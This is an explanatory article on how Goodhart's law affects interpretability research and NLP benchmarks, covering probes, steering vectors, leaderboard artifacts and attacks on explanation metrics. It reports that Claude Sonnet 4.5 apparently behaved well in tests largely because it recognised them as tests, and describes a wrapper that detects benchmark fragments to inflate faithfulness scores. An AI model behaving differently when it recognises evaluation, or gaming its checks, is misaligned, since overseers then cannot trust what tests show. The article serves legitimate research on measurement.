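# Goodhart effects of downstream task metrics on interpretability research

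## What the dispute is about, and how Goodhart's law applies

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. Engineers design the training procedure, but the network's abilities emerge during training, and in almost all cases nobody knows the internal steps behind them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

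Researchers disagree about how to tell when they understand a neural network. Some want every interpretability method tested on concrete tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, and compared with the simplest methods that already work. Others answer that such tests reward good engineering with labelled data without improving anyone's understanding of the network. People on both sides invoke Goodhart's law, an observation from economics that a measure tends to become less reliable once people try to raise it.

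### The tools

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and recomputes them layer by layer to predict the next word. These numbers are called activations, and most of the methods in the dispute work on them.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to read a property from activations. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher might collect a thousand harmful prompts and a thousand harmless ones, record the activations for each, and fit a linear function that separates the two sets. The function then scores any new prompt for harmfulness.

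A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. They can compute it by running the model on two prompts that differ in a single respect and taking the difference between the activations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector of this kind for that recognition, the measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to roughly 8%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the December 2025 post in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its turn to task-based research.

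Researchers have to choose a concept before they can build a probe or a steering vector for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature is a pattern that researchers take to stand for a concept. Researchers have used SAEs to find features that indicate whether a model has facts about the person or place in a sentence, although nobody had labelled the training data for familiarity.

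A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field, gives the example of induction heads. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in a text. After the text "ABABA", a language model can predict "B" because some heads search for an earlier "A" while others attend to whatever followed it. Researchers test such a claim by ablation. They replace the activations of those heads with zero, an average or values from another input, and check whether the model still predicts "B".

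A baseline is the simplest established method for a task, such as prompting the model or fitting a linear probe, and a new method has to beat it. Interpretability researchers learned the need for baselines early. Probing spread among language researchers from about 2016. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, critics then pointed out that many probes appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from a trained network's representations.

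### The two positions

That episode is a good part of the case for task scores. A large network has so many components that a patient researcher can find a pattern to fit almost any account of it, and an account that reads well feels like a discovery. "It is easy to fool ourselves when doing research," Google DeepMind's team wrote of its own experience. A task can show that an account is wrong. Testing a prediction is enough, even without a product or a benchmark. For example, if a single direction in the activations produces a model's refusals, removing that direction should make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Researchers who cannot name any such consequence of their explanation cannot find out if it is wrong, and it is hard to see how their finding differs from a story. The engineer's critique of 2023 had already made a version of this argument.

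Critics object that a task score measures results, which often take less effort to get from labels than from insight. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two measures of success, understanding a model and improving a chosen metric. Researchers who study a model's internals do extra work, then compete with black-box methods, which avoid that work by not looking inside the model. The research that survives is "whatever cleared that bar, not whatever produced understanding". This can happen without anyone cheating, as long as funders and reviewers keep backing the methods that win.

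A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could not have said what their theories would be good for before they had them, and that a demand for visible payoff within ten years might have steered them toward other work. The commenter suggests that this has already happened in AI, where early researchers were trying to understand cognition but the field set that goal aside with deep learning to pursue more legible metrics. The commenter concedes that such histories are easy to construct in hindsight. The AI example also supports both sides of the dispute, because pursuing metrics produced systems that work but explained very little about them.

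The two sides disagree about whether task scores still track understanding once researchers use those scores to choose their methods. Neither claims that understanding is worthless or that evidence is optional.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on the auditing of British universities, *'Improving ratings'*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's version is more careful because it presupposes a relationship that held before anyone tried to use it for control.

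In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four ways this can happen. The interpretability examples below are hypothetical.

- Regressional: whoever selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it. A laboratory trains fifty SAEs, tests each on the same few hundred harmful prompts and publishes the winner. Part of the winner's lead is luck, and it shrinks on new prompts.
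- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Among simple linear probes, accuracy says something about what the network represents in an accessible form. If researchers chase accuracy with larger and larger probes, the top scores eventually come from probes that work out the answer for themselves.
- Causal: somebody intervenes to raise the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. Suppose that the circuits researchers understand best also reproduce most of the model's behaviour. A researcher can then raise the share of reproduced behaviour by adding components to a circuit, without being able to explain any of them.
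- Adversarial: an agent with different goals exploits the proxy. Reviewers ask that new methods beat a baseline, and an author who needs the publication tunes the new method for a month and the baseline for an afternoon. A model trained to escape a probe's notice could play the same role.

These effects often occur together. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect the most fundamental, because it arises with any inexact measure. How much harm each effect does depends on how hard people optimise. Jack Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic team behind the Sonnet 4.5 steering, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers who check a score once at the end optimise for it far less than those who use it to choose each week's experiments.

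### The regressional case in numbers

Let a method's score M be the sum of the understanding it yields, G, and a discrepancy ξ that has nothing to do with understanding, so that M = G + ξ. Let G and ξ be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Zero then stands for the average method. The expected understanding at a given score m is

E[G | M = m] = m × Cov(G, M) / Var(M) = m × 1 / (1 + 1) = m / 2.

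A method that scores 2 therefore has an expected understanding of 1 and an expected noise of 1. Given the score, G still has a variance of 1/2, or a standard deviation of about 0.71, so there is about an 8% chance that the method yields less understanding than the average one. Comparisons between methods are less reliable still, since a method that scores 2 yields more understanding than one that scores 1.5 only about 60% of the time. If a field tries a hundred methods and picks the one with the highest score, that method will on average score about 3.5 and yield an understanding of about 1.8, while the method with the most understanding would average about 2.5.

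Even so, the higher score remains the better choice. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes the proxy in this case as "inefficient, but it's not doomed", then argues that this view is too optimistic. The outcome depends heavily on the shape of the noise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same sum and ask how goal and measure correlate among the top scorers alone. With normal noise, the correlation falls to zero as selection tightens, but extremely slowly. When the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are much more common, the correlation among top scorers turns negative and further optimisation does harm. They call this the strong form of Goodhart's law; in the weak form, further optimisation is merely useless. They warn that with thick-tailed noise, even where measure and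 goal correlate at 0.9 overall, selecting more narrowly than roughly the top half can be counter-productive. In interpretability, a thick tail might come from a flawed test set. If every harmful prompt in it has the same odd formatting, a method that detects the formatting will score almost perfectly.

Interpretability gives most reason to doubt the assumption that G and ξ are independent. A method built on labelled data may score well because its makers skipped the slow work of understanding, and in that case ξ tends to be high where G is low. As an invented example, suppose that ξ has variance 4 and a correlation of −0.75 with G, and that the two are jointly normal. The covariance of G and ξ is then −1.5, so Cov(G, M) = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and Var(M) = 1 + 4 − 3 = 2. A method that scores 2 now has an expected understanding of −0.5, below the average method, and higher scores lower the expectation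 further. This happens even though the noise is normal and has no thick tail. Dependence can also help. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), which drops the independence assumption, shows that when the covariance between goal and discrepancy comes near its limiting value, the correlation between goal and metric can be arbitrarily close to one. Which way the dependence runs in interpretability has to be determined by studying the research itself.

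### Gaming and displacement

The dispute involves two kinds of score. A task metric measures how well a method does a job outside interpretability, such as the share of harmful requests that a detector catches. An explanation score rates the explanation itself. If a researcher describes a neuron as responding to dog breeds, others can use the description to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to new text, and compare the prediction with the actual activations. The error with which an SAE rebuilds the original activations is also an explanation score. Such scores can be hard to interpret. Google DeepMind's team, for example, asks what a lower but still non-zero error means, and what error would be low enough. Explanation scores seem closer to measuring understanding than task metrics do, but they are also proxies that people can optimise, so distrust of task metrics is not in itself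 a reason to trust explanation scores.

Either kind of score can be gamed, meaning that it rises while the property it was meant to measure does not. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on strategic deception. The team recommends that researchers attack their own work, for example by testing on different data. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of the post on LessWrong, objects that the team does not explain how a researcher would notice that a task had stopped tracking its goal.

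Displacement is a different failure, and new test data will not reveal it. The score rises because the task is done better, but by methods that tell us nothing about how the model works. For example, a classifier trained on ten thousand labelled prompts might catch more harmful requests than any SAE, on the original test set and on every new one. The score is still a good measure of detection, and nobody has gamed it. The problem is that people wanted to understand the model, and the task never required them to. In the sum above, ξ is now real skill at the task rather than noise, but that skill was gained without understanding the model.

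Displacement also counts as a Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense if competition broke a real relationship between detection and understanding. That would be the case if for a time only those who understood a model could detect harmful requests well, and competition then produced detectors that needed no such understanding. If detection never had much to do with understanding, the researchers simply picked the wrong measure. Displacement is a loss for a scientist who hoped to learn how the model recognises harm, because a plain classifier's success shows at most that the information was there to find. It is no loss for a company that just needs harmful requests stopped.

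The same three questions therefore apply to each of the following cases, from language-processing leaderboards to the studies of 2026. Were researchers raising a task metric or an explanation score? Did the property that the score was meant to measure rise with it? If it did, did anyone understand the model better afterwards?

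## Leaderboards in natural language processing and what their critics found

Natural language processing is the branch of computer science that builds systems to read and produce human language. Its researchers have compared their systems on shared tests since at least the 1990s, and in arguing about those tests they have addressed many of the questions that interpretability researchers are now disputing.

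A benchmark is a dataset with correct answers and a rule for scoring a system's output against them. A leaderboard ranks systems by score. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, distinguish a benchmark from the task it is meant to measure. For example, answering multiple-choice questions about a passage is a task, and accuracy on one set of questions about English personal narratives is a benchmark for it. They add that there is no general way to prove that a benchmark faithfully measures its task.

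The best-known leaderboard of the period ranked models on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks from 2018. Such collections gave the field a common target. Zachary Lipton, interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), describes ten to fifteen years in which academics proposed benchmarks and then aimed hundreds of models at each.

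By 2021, according to Bowman and Dahl, systems approached or exceeded human performance on all nine GLUE tasks. When the organisers of GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, asked for harder datasets in 2019, they had to exclude most submissions because the language model BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of human crowd workers on them. Newer models then effectively saturated the remaining eight tasks. Yet the same systems could fail badly on simple test cases for the skills the leaderboards were supposed to measure.

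### Correct labels without the reasoning

Part of the explanation came from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To build the large dataset SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a sentence, the premise, and asked them to write three hypotheses: one definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one definitely false. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. The true hypothesis was that at least three people are on a loading dock, the uncertain one was that she sells the sticks to provide for her family, and the false one was that she is not taking money for them.

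In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task is to judge whether a hypothesis follows from its premise, so a classifier that never saw the premises could not have been doing it. The classifier still labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for guessing.

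The classifier had learned patterns in how the workers wrote. Workers often added "nobody" or "no" to make a sentence false, and replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", to write a true one. Sentences that could be either true or false tended to be longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their sample of a true sentence described two dogs in a field as animals outdoors.

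Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard examples, which it got wrong. The best of the three full inference systems they retrained scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. About two thirds of its errors therefore fell on a third of the examples. The system had learned to compare the two sentences to some extent, because it got most of the hard examples right and the hypothesis-only classifier got none. But its overall score overstated how well it could do so, so part of the task metric's rise was gaming in the previous section's sense.

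Deleting the easy examples creates problems of its own. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains in the other two classes and becomes a clue for those. Some of the clues are also legitimate, such as the word "animal" in a sentence that follows from one about a dog.

The problem persisted in systems built after 2018. The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* recounts how BERT scored 77% on a test of argument comprehension where guessing gives 50% and the previous best system had reached 71%. Niven and Kao, who ran the test, distrusted the result and investigated it instead of announcing a record. Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not help much. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on inference data that language models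 wrote. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on human ones, so the models may share patterns of their own. In April 2026, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* tested a training method that gives less weight to examples with strong clues of this kind. Its list of telltale words for contradictions still includes "nobody", "no" and "never".

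### What the rank leaves out

A system can also earn its score fairly and still be of little use to anyone. In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) use the economic concept of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a good, to compare a system's value to its users with its value on a leaderboard, where only rank counts.

Leaderboards and users value systems differently in three ways. A small gain in accuracy is useful to a user, but it counts on a leaderboard only if the system overtakes another. A model's size, energy use and delay matter to users, but most leaderboards ignore them. Users also care whether a system copes with unfamiliar text and treats groups of people fairly, but neither affects its rank unless the test data happen to cover it. In the paper's example, a simple word-counting model scores 78% on a task, an older neural network 81% and a BERT-based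 system 92%. A light model that scored 85% might suit many users best, but the leaderboard would not reward its makers for building it.

Researchers built light models anyway. DistilBERT is 40% smaller than BERT and 60% faster, and by its developers' measure it keeps 97% of BERT's language understanding. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky mention DistilBERT and conclude only that the incentive to build it came from outside the leaderboard. They want leaderboards to require figures for model size, energy use and speed so that users can re-rank the systems themselves.

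Leaderboards that ignore cost also favour whoever has the most money. The computational linguist Anna Rogers made this criticism in 2019, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky build on it. Scientists also cannot tell from the winning system's score why it won if it has both a new design and ten times the training data. This resembles displacement, since the system's success may not teach anyone much about language or how to build such systems.

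Critics use the term "SOTA-chasing", from "state of the art", for papers that report a new record and add little else that other researchers can use. Reviewers can encourage the habit by rejecting papers whose models do not set a record. By contrast, participants in TREC, a long-running series of text search evaluations, sign a form that forbids them to advertise their results. The overview of one TREC track compared language models, other neural networks and traditional methods as groups, so readers learned more about what works than they would have from the name of a winner.

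*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that to succeed, a method has to suit the tasks its field happens to treat as canonical. Its experiments show that choosing different tasks can greatly change how methods compare.

### Whether the test measures the ability

Researchers treat a few influential AI benchmarks as measures of general progress. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that a particular dataset cannot support so broad a claim. The paper applies the concept of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists use the concept to assess personality tests, because nobody can observe a personality trait directly and check the test against it.

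Bowman and Dahl accept much of the criticism but want to repair benchmarks rather than abandon them. They set four criteria:

- A clearly better score should be strong evidence of a better grasp of the task. The test therefore has to cover the full range of relevant language and leave no shortcuts of the kind Gururangan and colleagues found.
- Test examples need correct and unambiguous labels. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that about 20% of examples across several inference datasets are significantly ambiguous. A model can learn which answer most annotators choose in such cases and so appear to beat any individual human.
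- The test set has to be large enough to detect the differences that matter. A few thousand examples are typically enough to confirm a rise from 80% to 81%. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the remaining errors, but confirming it takes about a hundred times as many examples.
- A benchmark should favour systems without harmful social biases over otherwise equal systems that have them.

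They believe that no current benchmark for any difficult, broad language-understanding task meets all four. They also reject the popular shortcut of keeping only examples that an existing model gets wrong. Scores on such a test are low at first, but a new system can score higher than the old one by making different errors, without making fewer.

These criteria have had limited effect on practice. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) examined how well language-model benchmarks meet standards of construct validity. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of the benchmarks in that study had a contested definition of what they measured or none, and slightly under half had no justification or evidence that they measured it.

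### The case for leaderboards

Despite these problems, a careful test in image recognition found that an old leaderboard was still useful. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost ten years, often tuning their models on the same images they reported scores for. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photos from the same site and a similar period and giving crowd workers the same instructions.

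All the models did worse on the new images, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, a loss equal to about five years of progress. The best one fell from 83% to 72%. But each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, so the later models did not lose the most accuracy, as they should have if researchers had merely fitted their models to the old images over years of tuning. The ranking barely changed. The first-place model dropped to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, but they had been only 0.4 points apart. Recht and colleagues attribute the lower scores mainly to slightly harder images in the new set. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models almost exactly matched their original accuracies.

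This is good evidence against the fear that reusing a test set makes its rankings meaningless, but weaker evidence against the other criticisms. Because the new images came from the same source under the same instructions, any shortcut in the old set is probably in the new one too. Similarly, a hypothesis-only classifier would probably do about as well on a rebuilt SNLI test set as on the original, if new workers followed the old instructions.

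Andrew Gordon Wilson, another of Goldblum and colleagues' interviewees, credits ImageNet with starting the deep-learning revolution. Many researchers had looked down on neural networks, he recalls, until striking results on a benchmark that everyone understood changed their minds. He also thinks fears of overfitting may be overblown. But he thinks the standard benchmarks are now so nearly solved that winning them depends more on engineering detail and computing power than on new ideas. Bowman, in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warns critics that researchers who dwell on failures have spread false claims about the limits of the best systems, which damages the field's credibility.

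### A live leaderboard under commercial pressure

Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, lets visitors type any prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The organisers estimate each model's strength from its wins and losses, much as chess federations rate players. Because visitors supply the prompts, there is no fixed test set to become less useful with reuse.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million of these comparisons and found that the organisers let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Each version receives a limited number of votes, so its score depends partly on luck, and publishing only the best one produces the regressional Goodhart effect from the previous section. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues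 entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, well within the margin of error, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Companies can also train on the prompts Arena users write. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test of Arena-style prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received under a third. They disclose that most of the team worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. A competitor has reasons to look for unfairness, though the experiment with identical copies does not depend on anyone's good faith.

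The Arena result is consistent with the ImageNet one. Recht and colleagues compared models that spanned a decade and differed widely in accuracy, so a little noise could not reorder most of them. In the Arena, many models have nearly the same score, and developers benefit greatly from ranking first.

### Predictions for interpretability benchmarks

If interpretability research follows the same course, its benchmarks should show the following patterns.

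- High-scoring methods will exploit artefacts in the test data. A benchmark for detecting harmful requests would show this if a classifier that read only the text's formatting, and never the model's activations, came close to the winner.
- Labels and compute will beat ideas. Where the rules allow labelled examples, methods that use them will lead, and much of the lead will disappear when every method gets the same data and computing budget.
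- Researchers will neglect costs that the score leaves out. These include collecting labels, training a sparse autoencoder, and the hours someone spends reading its features.
- Rankings will transfer better than scores. On new data for the same task, most methods will do worse but stay in roughly the same order. A different choice of tasks may well change the order.
- Narrow wins will shrink when somebody else repeats the comparison, especially if the authors tried many versions of their own method and few of the baseline.

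The fourth prediction favours benchmarks, and a fair test of the analogy has to look for it as seriously as for the others.

The analogy has a serious weakness, however, because language tasks mostly have correct answers, while the true mechanism inside a trained language model is usually unknown. A reader can check whether the woman on the loading dock is taking money, and researchers can count the minority of cases that are disputed. This is why Gururangan and colleagues could show that a high score was misleading, and why Recht and colleagues could label new images. Researchers who score explanations of neurons or rank circuits by faithfulness usually have no correct answer to check a high-scoring explanation against.

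Interpretability researchers can use the correct answers from a task such as detecting harmful requests, but those answers describe the requests, not the model's internal workings. Or they can build a small model whose mechanism they know in advance, but they still have to show that a method that works on it also works on a model that nobody designed by hand.

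## Explanation scores that were raised without better explanations

Many methods explain a text classifier's decision by highlighting words in its input. If a model classifies "I like this movie. The acting is great." as a positive review, such a method might highlight "like" and "great". The highlight is plausible if a human reader would have picked the same words, and faithful if the model relied on them. Researchers can't directly observe which words the model relied on, so they estimate faithfulness by deleting words and measuring how the model's confidence changes. The resulting explanation score can rise substantially while the explanations stay the same.

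### How ERASER scores a highlight

The most widely used scores of this kind come from a benchmark modelled on GLUE. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven language datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support the right answer. They proposed two measures of faithfulness:

- Comprehensiveness is the model's confidence on the full input minus its confidence with the highlighted words removed. A high value suggests that the model needed those words.
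- Sufficiency is the model's confidence on the full input minus its confidence on the highlighted words alone. A low value suggests that those words were enough.

Before anyone optimised for them, the scores separated good methods from bad. On film reviews, random highlights had a comprehensiveness of 0.058, while LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, had 0.187. DeYoung and colleagues still called the measures a starting point and called their leaderboard a "results board". They released the test sets publicly, partly because they did not consider the choice of metrics settled.

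Deleting words to test an explanation has a weakness that was known early. When a tenth of a review's words are missing, the confidence of a classifier trained on whole reviews may drop because the text is unlike its training data, not because those words mattered.

### A wrapper that recognises the test

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, turned this weakness into a method for raising the scores. They trained a detector to tell ordinary inputs from the fragments that the benchmark feeds to a model. The detector also identifies which label the model had predicted for the original text, so with two labels it chooses among five cases. A wrapper around the classifier then does one of three things:

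1. If the input is an ordinary text, it passes the text to the original classifier and returns the usual answer.
2. If the input consists only of highlighted words, it returns a confidence of 1 in the predicted label.
3. If the input is a text without its highlighted words, it returns a confidence of 0 in that label.

In their example, the classifier is 0.7 confident that the short film review above is positive. Without the highlighted words its confidence is 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The wrapper detects the fragment and returns 0 instead of 0.4, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the highest value possible for this review. The prediction for the full review and the highlighted words do not change.

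Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both measures. Let c be the confidence on the full text, a the confidence on the highlighted words alone, and b the confidence on the remaining words. Then

comprehensiveness + sufficiency = (c − b) + (a − c) = a − b.

The confidence on the full text cancels out, so the sum depends only on how the model treats fragments. It reaches its maximum of 1 when a = 1 and b = 0, which are the values the wrapper returns.

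They tested the wrapper on five of the ERASER datasets, highlighting the top 10% of words in each text. F1 measures how good the predictions are, on a scale up to 100. With LIME's highlights, the scores changed as follows:

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness | Sum of both scores | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies (film reviews) | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.37 → 0.82 | 92.4 → 92.4 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.09 → 0.73 | 0.16 → 1.00 | 58.4 → 58.4 |
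| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 0.16 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.79 | 58.2 → 58.2 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.31 → 0.77 | 0.07 → 0.73 | 71.4 → 71.0 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.09 → 0.91 | −0.14 → 0.85 | 90.7 → 90.0 |

Averaged over four ways of choosing the highlights, comprehensiveness rose by 0.59 on Movies and 0.63 on BoolQ, while sufficiency rose by only 0.05 and 0.20. Sufficiency had less room to improve. On Movies, the original classifier was already 85.8% confident given only the highlighted words, but it was also 77.7% confident given only the remaining words.

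The most damaging result is that, on MultiRC, random highlights with the wrapper had a combined score of 0.47, while the best real method without the wrapper had 0.11. Random highlights are chosen without using the model, so they cannot contain information about how it works.

The published scores for random highlights are identical on Movies and BoolQ, and two sets of FEVER scores repeat those for Evidence Inference, which looks like a copying mistake. F1 also drops slightly on MultiRC and FEVER because the detector sometimes mistakes an ordinary text for a fragment, which changes some predictions. Neither problem affects the main finding, since LIME's scores differ across all five datasets and rise steeply on each.

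### The attack on EVAL-X

Other explainable systems have two parts. A selector picks a few features of the input, and a predictor labels the input from those features alone. If researchers train the parts together, the selector can learn to classify the input itself and encode the label in its choice of features. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed this with handwritten digits. One such system selected a single pixel per image and still identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. The pixel's position can encode the digit for the predictor, even though a single pixel does not show the digit's shape.

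Jethani and colleagues' remedy, EVAL-X, is a separate evaluator trained on inputs with a random half of the features hidden. It never trains alongside the selector, so it cannot learn the code. Given the single pixels, EVAL-X was 11.4% accurate, about chance for ten digits. Its accuracy was 86.7% with a selector that Jethani and colleagues designed to avoid such codes.

On film reviews, Hsia and colleagues found two ways to keep EVAL-X from detecting an encoding. They counted an encoding as detected if the evaluator's accuracy fell more than ten points below the classifier's 92.5%. For the simpler attack, they calculated how much more often each word appears in reviews with one label than the other. After the classifier made its prediction, they highlighted the words most typical of the predicted label. The evaluator's accuracy was 83.7% with ten highlighted words and 92.4% with a hundred,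 so EVAL-X did not detect the encoding. Accuracy was 61.5% with one word and 77.6% with five, so EVAL-X would have detected the encoding in those cases.

The other attack used four models trained to imitate the evaluator, and highlighted words that most of them associated with the predicted label. The attack went undetected when it highlighted fifty or more words. An attacker with access to the evaluator itself would need to highlight only one.

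The EVAL-X result is less clear-cut than the ERASER one. EVAL-X measures whether the highlighted features support the label, and words typical of positive reviews are evidence that a review is positive, so the high score was arguably correct. But the highlights contained no information about how the classifier had reached its decision, so a high EVAL-X score is not evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model.

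### Searching for the best-scoring explanation

A year earlier, Zhou and Shah (2022) had optimised the same two ERASER scores in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* and judged them much more favourably. They reasoned that if a high score means a good explanation, one could search for the explanation with the highest score. Their program ranks the words in a sentence from most to least important, adding one word at a time and keeping the hundred best partial rankings at each step. They ran it on a sentiment classifier, using film-review sentences that averaged 19 words.

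As expected, the search beat existing methods on the scores it was optimising. It reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020, compared with 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME, the best existing method. Sufficiency is given here in its original form, where lower is better. Zhou and Shah then tested the search's explanations in ways it had not optimised for, to find out whether it had merely exploited the formula.

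- Removing words in order of importance changed the classifier's decision after 25.2% of the words on average, the best result of any method. LIME needed 28.1%.
- Removing only the top word changed the decision in 25.0% of cases, compared with 25.5% for LIME and 26.4% for occlusion, a method that scores each word by the effect of deleting it and so wins this test by construction.
- When they shuffled the rankings with random noise, the search's scores fell slightly faster than those of other methods on some measures but stayed ahead on the scores it had optimised. If its explanations had depended on quirks of particular fragments, the scores should have collapsed.
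- They also randomised the labels and planted words that gave the new label away, so that a model had to rely on those words. The search found single planted words perfectly. With whole planted sentences it was the best method in one version of the test (92% of the planted words, against 84% for LIME) and behind LIME in another (67% against 72%).

A random explanation beat every real method on one measure, the insertion rank correlation. It measures how steadily confidence rises as words are added to an empty text, from least to most important. Random rankings scored 0.599, the search 0.423 and LIME 0.342. Words that count against the prediction rank lowest by convention, so a good ranking adds them first. They push confidence down before the supporting words raise it again, and that dip lowers the score. Words added in random order raise confidence more or less steadily. Zhou and Shah conclude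 that the measure is flawed, which is convincing because they explain exactly why it favours random rankings.

Zhou and Shah's results are compatible with the wrapper results because they searched for a better highlight for a fixed classifier, whereas Hsia and colleagues kept the highlight fixed and changed the classifier. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency seem fairly safe for comparing explanations of one fixed model, at least on short sentences, but not for comparing models.

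### Whether honest researchers would do this

Probably no honest researcher would build a wrapper that recognises the test, and a reviewer who found one would probably reject the paper. The experiment is not evidence that any published score is fraudulent, or that the scores were useless before anyone attacked them. In reply to this objection, Hsia and colleagues argue that the purpose of a benchmark is to make people optimise for it. Researchers had to make real advances in computer vision to lower the error on ImageNet, whereas the ERASER scores can approach their maximum without any advance in explanation.

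Researchers also openly optimise models for these scores. *UNIREX* (2021) describes a framework that trains the classifier and the highlighter together and includes comprehensiveness and sufficiency in the training objective. The aim is a model that actually depends on the highlighted words. But a model could also satisfy the objective by learning to treat fragments differently from whole texts, as the wrapper does. A reviewer could not tell from the two scores alone which had happened, and would find no separate detector in the model.

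Comparing explanation scores between models can mislead even if nobody optimises the scores. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two linear models of four inputs, all equal to 1. The first model weights the inputs 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second weights them 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Because the models are linear, their weights explain them perfectly. Removing the first model's inputs in order of importance lowers its output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second model the average is 0.90. The scores differ only because the second model relies mostly on a single input.

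Real language models differ in the same way. On one dataset, the highest comprehensiveness any explanation could reach averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compared models on such scores. They propose rescaling each score relative to the lowest and highest values possible for that model and input, and report that this can substantially change which models appear most faithful.

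The HotpotQA leaderboard for question answering offers some evidence that a score can become less related to human ratings when many teams pursue it in good faith. Systems on the leaderboard answer a question and list the sentences that support the answer, and they are ranked by how closely both match human annotations. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022), Schuff, Adel and colleagues had crowd workers rate the output of ten of these systems, for instance on whether the explanation helped them judge the answer. The correlation between the ranking score and the ratings, calculated over a moving twelve-month window of submissions, fell from moderately positive to weak and in some cases negative. Schuff and colleagues explain that a score may be valid for the systems on which people first checked it, but teams then build new systems to raise the score without anyone checking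 whether it is valid for those too.

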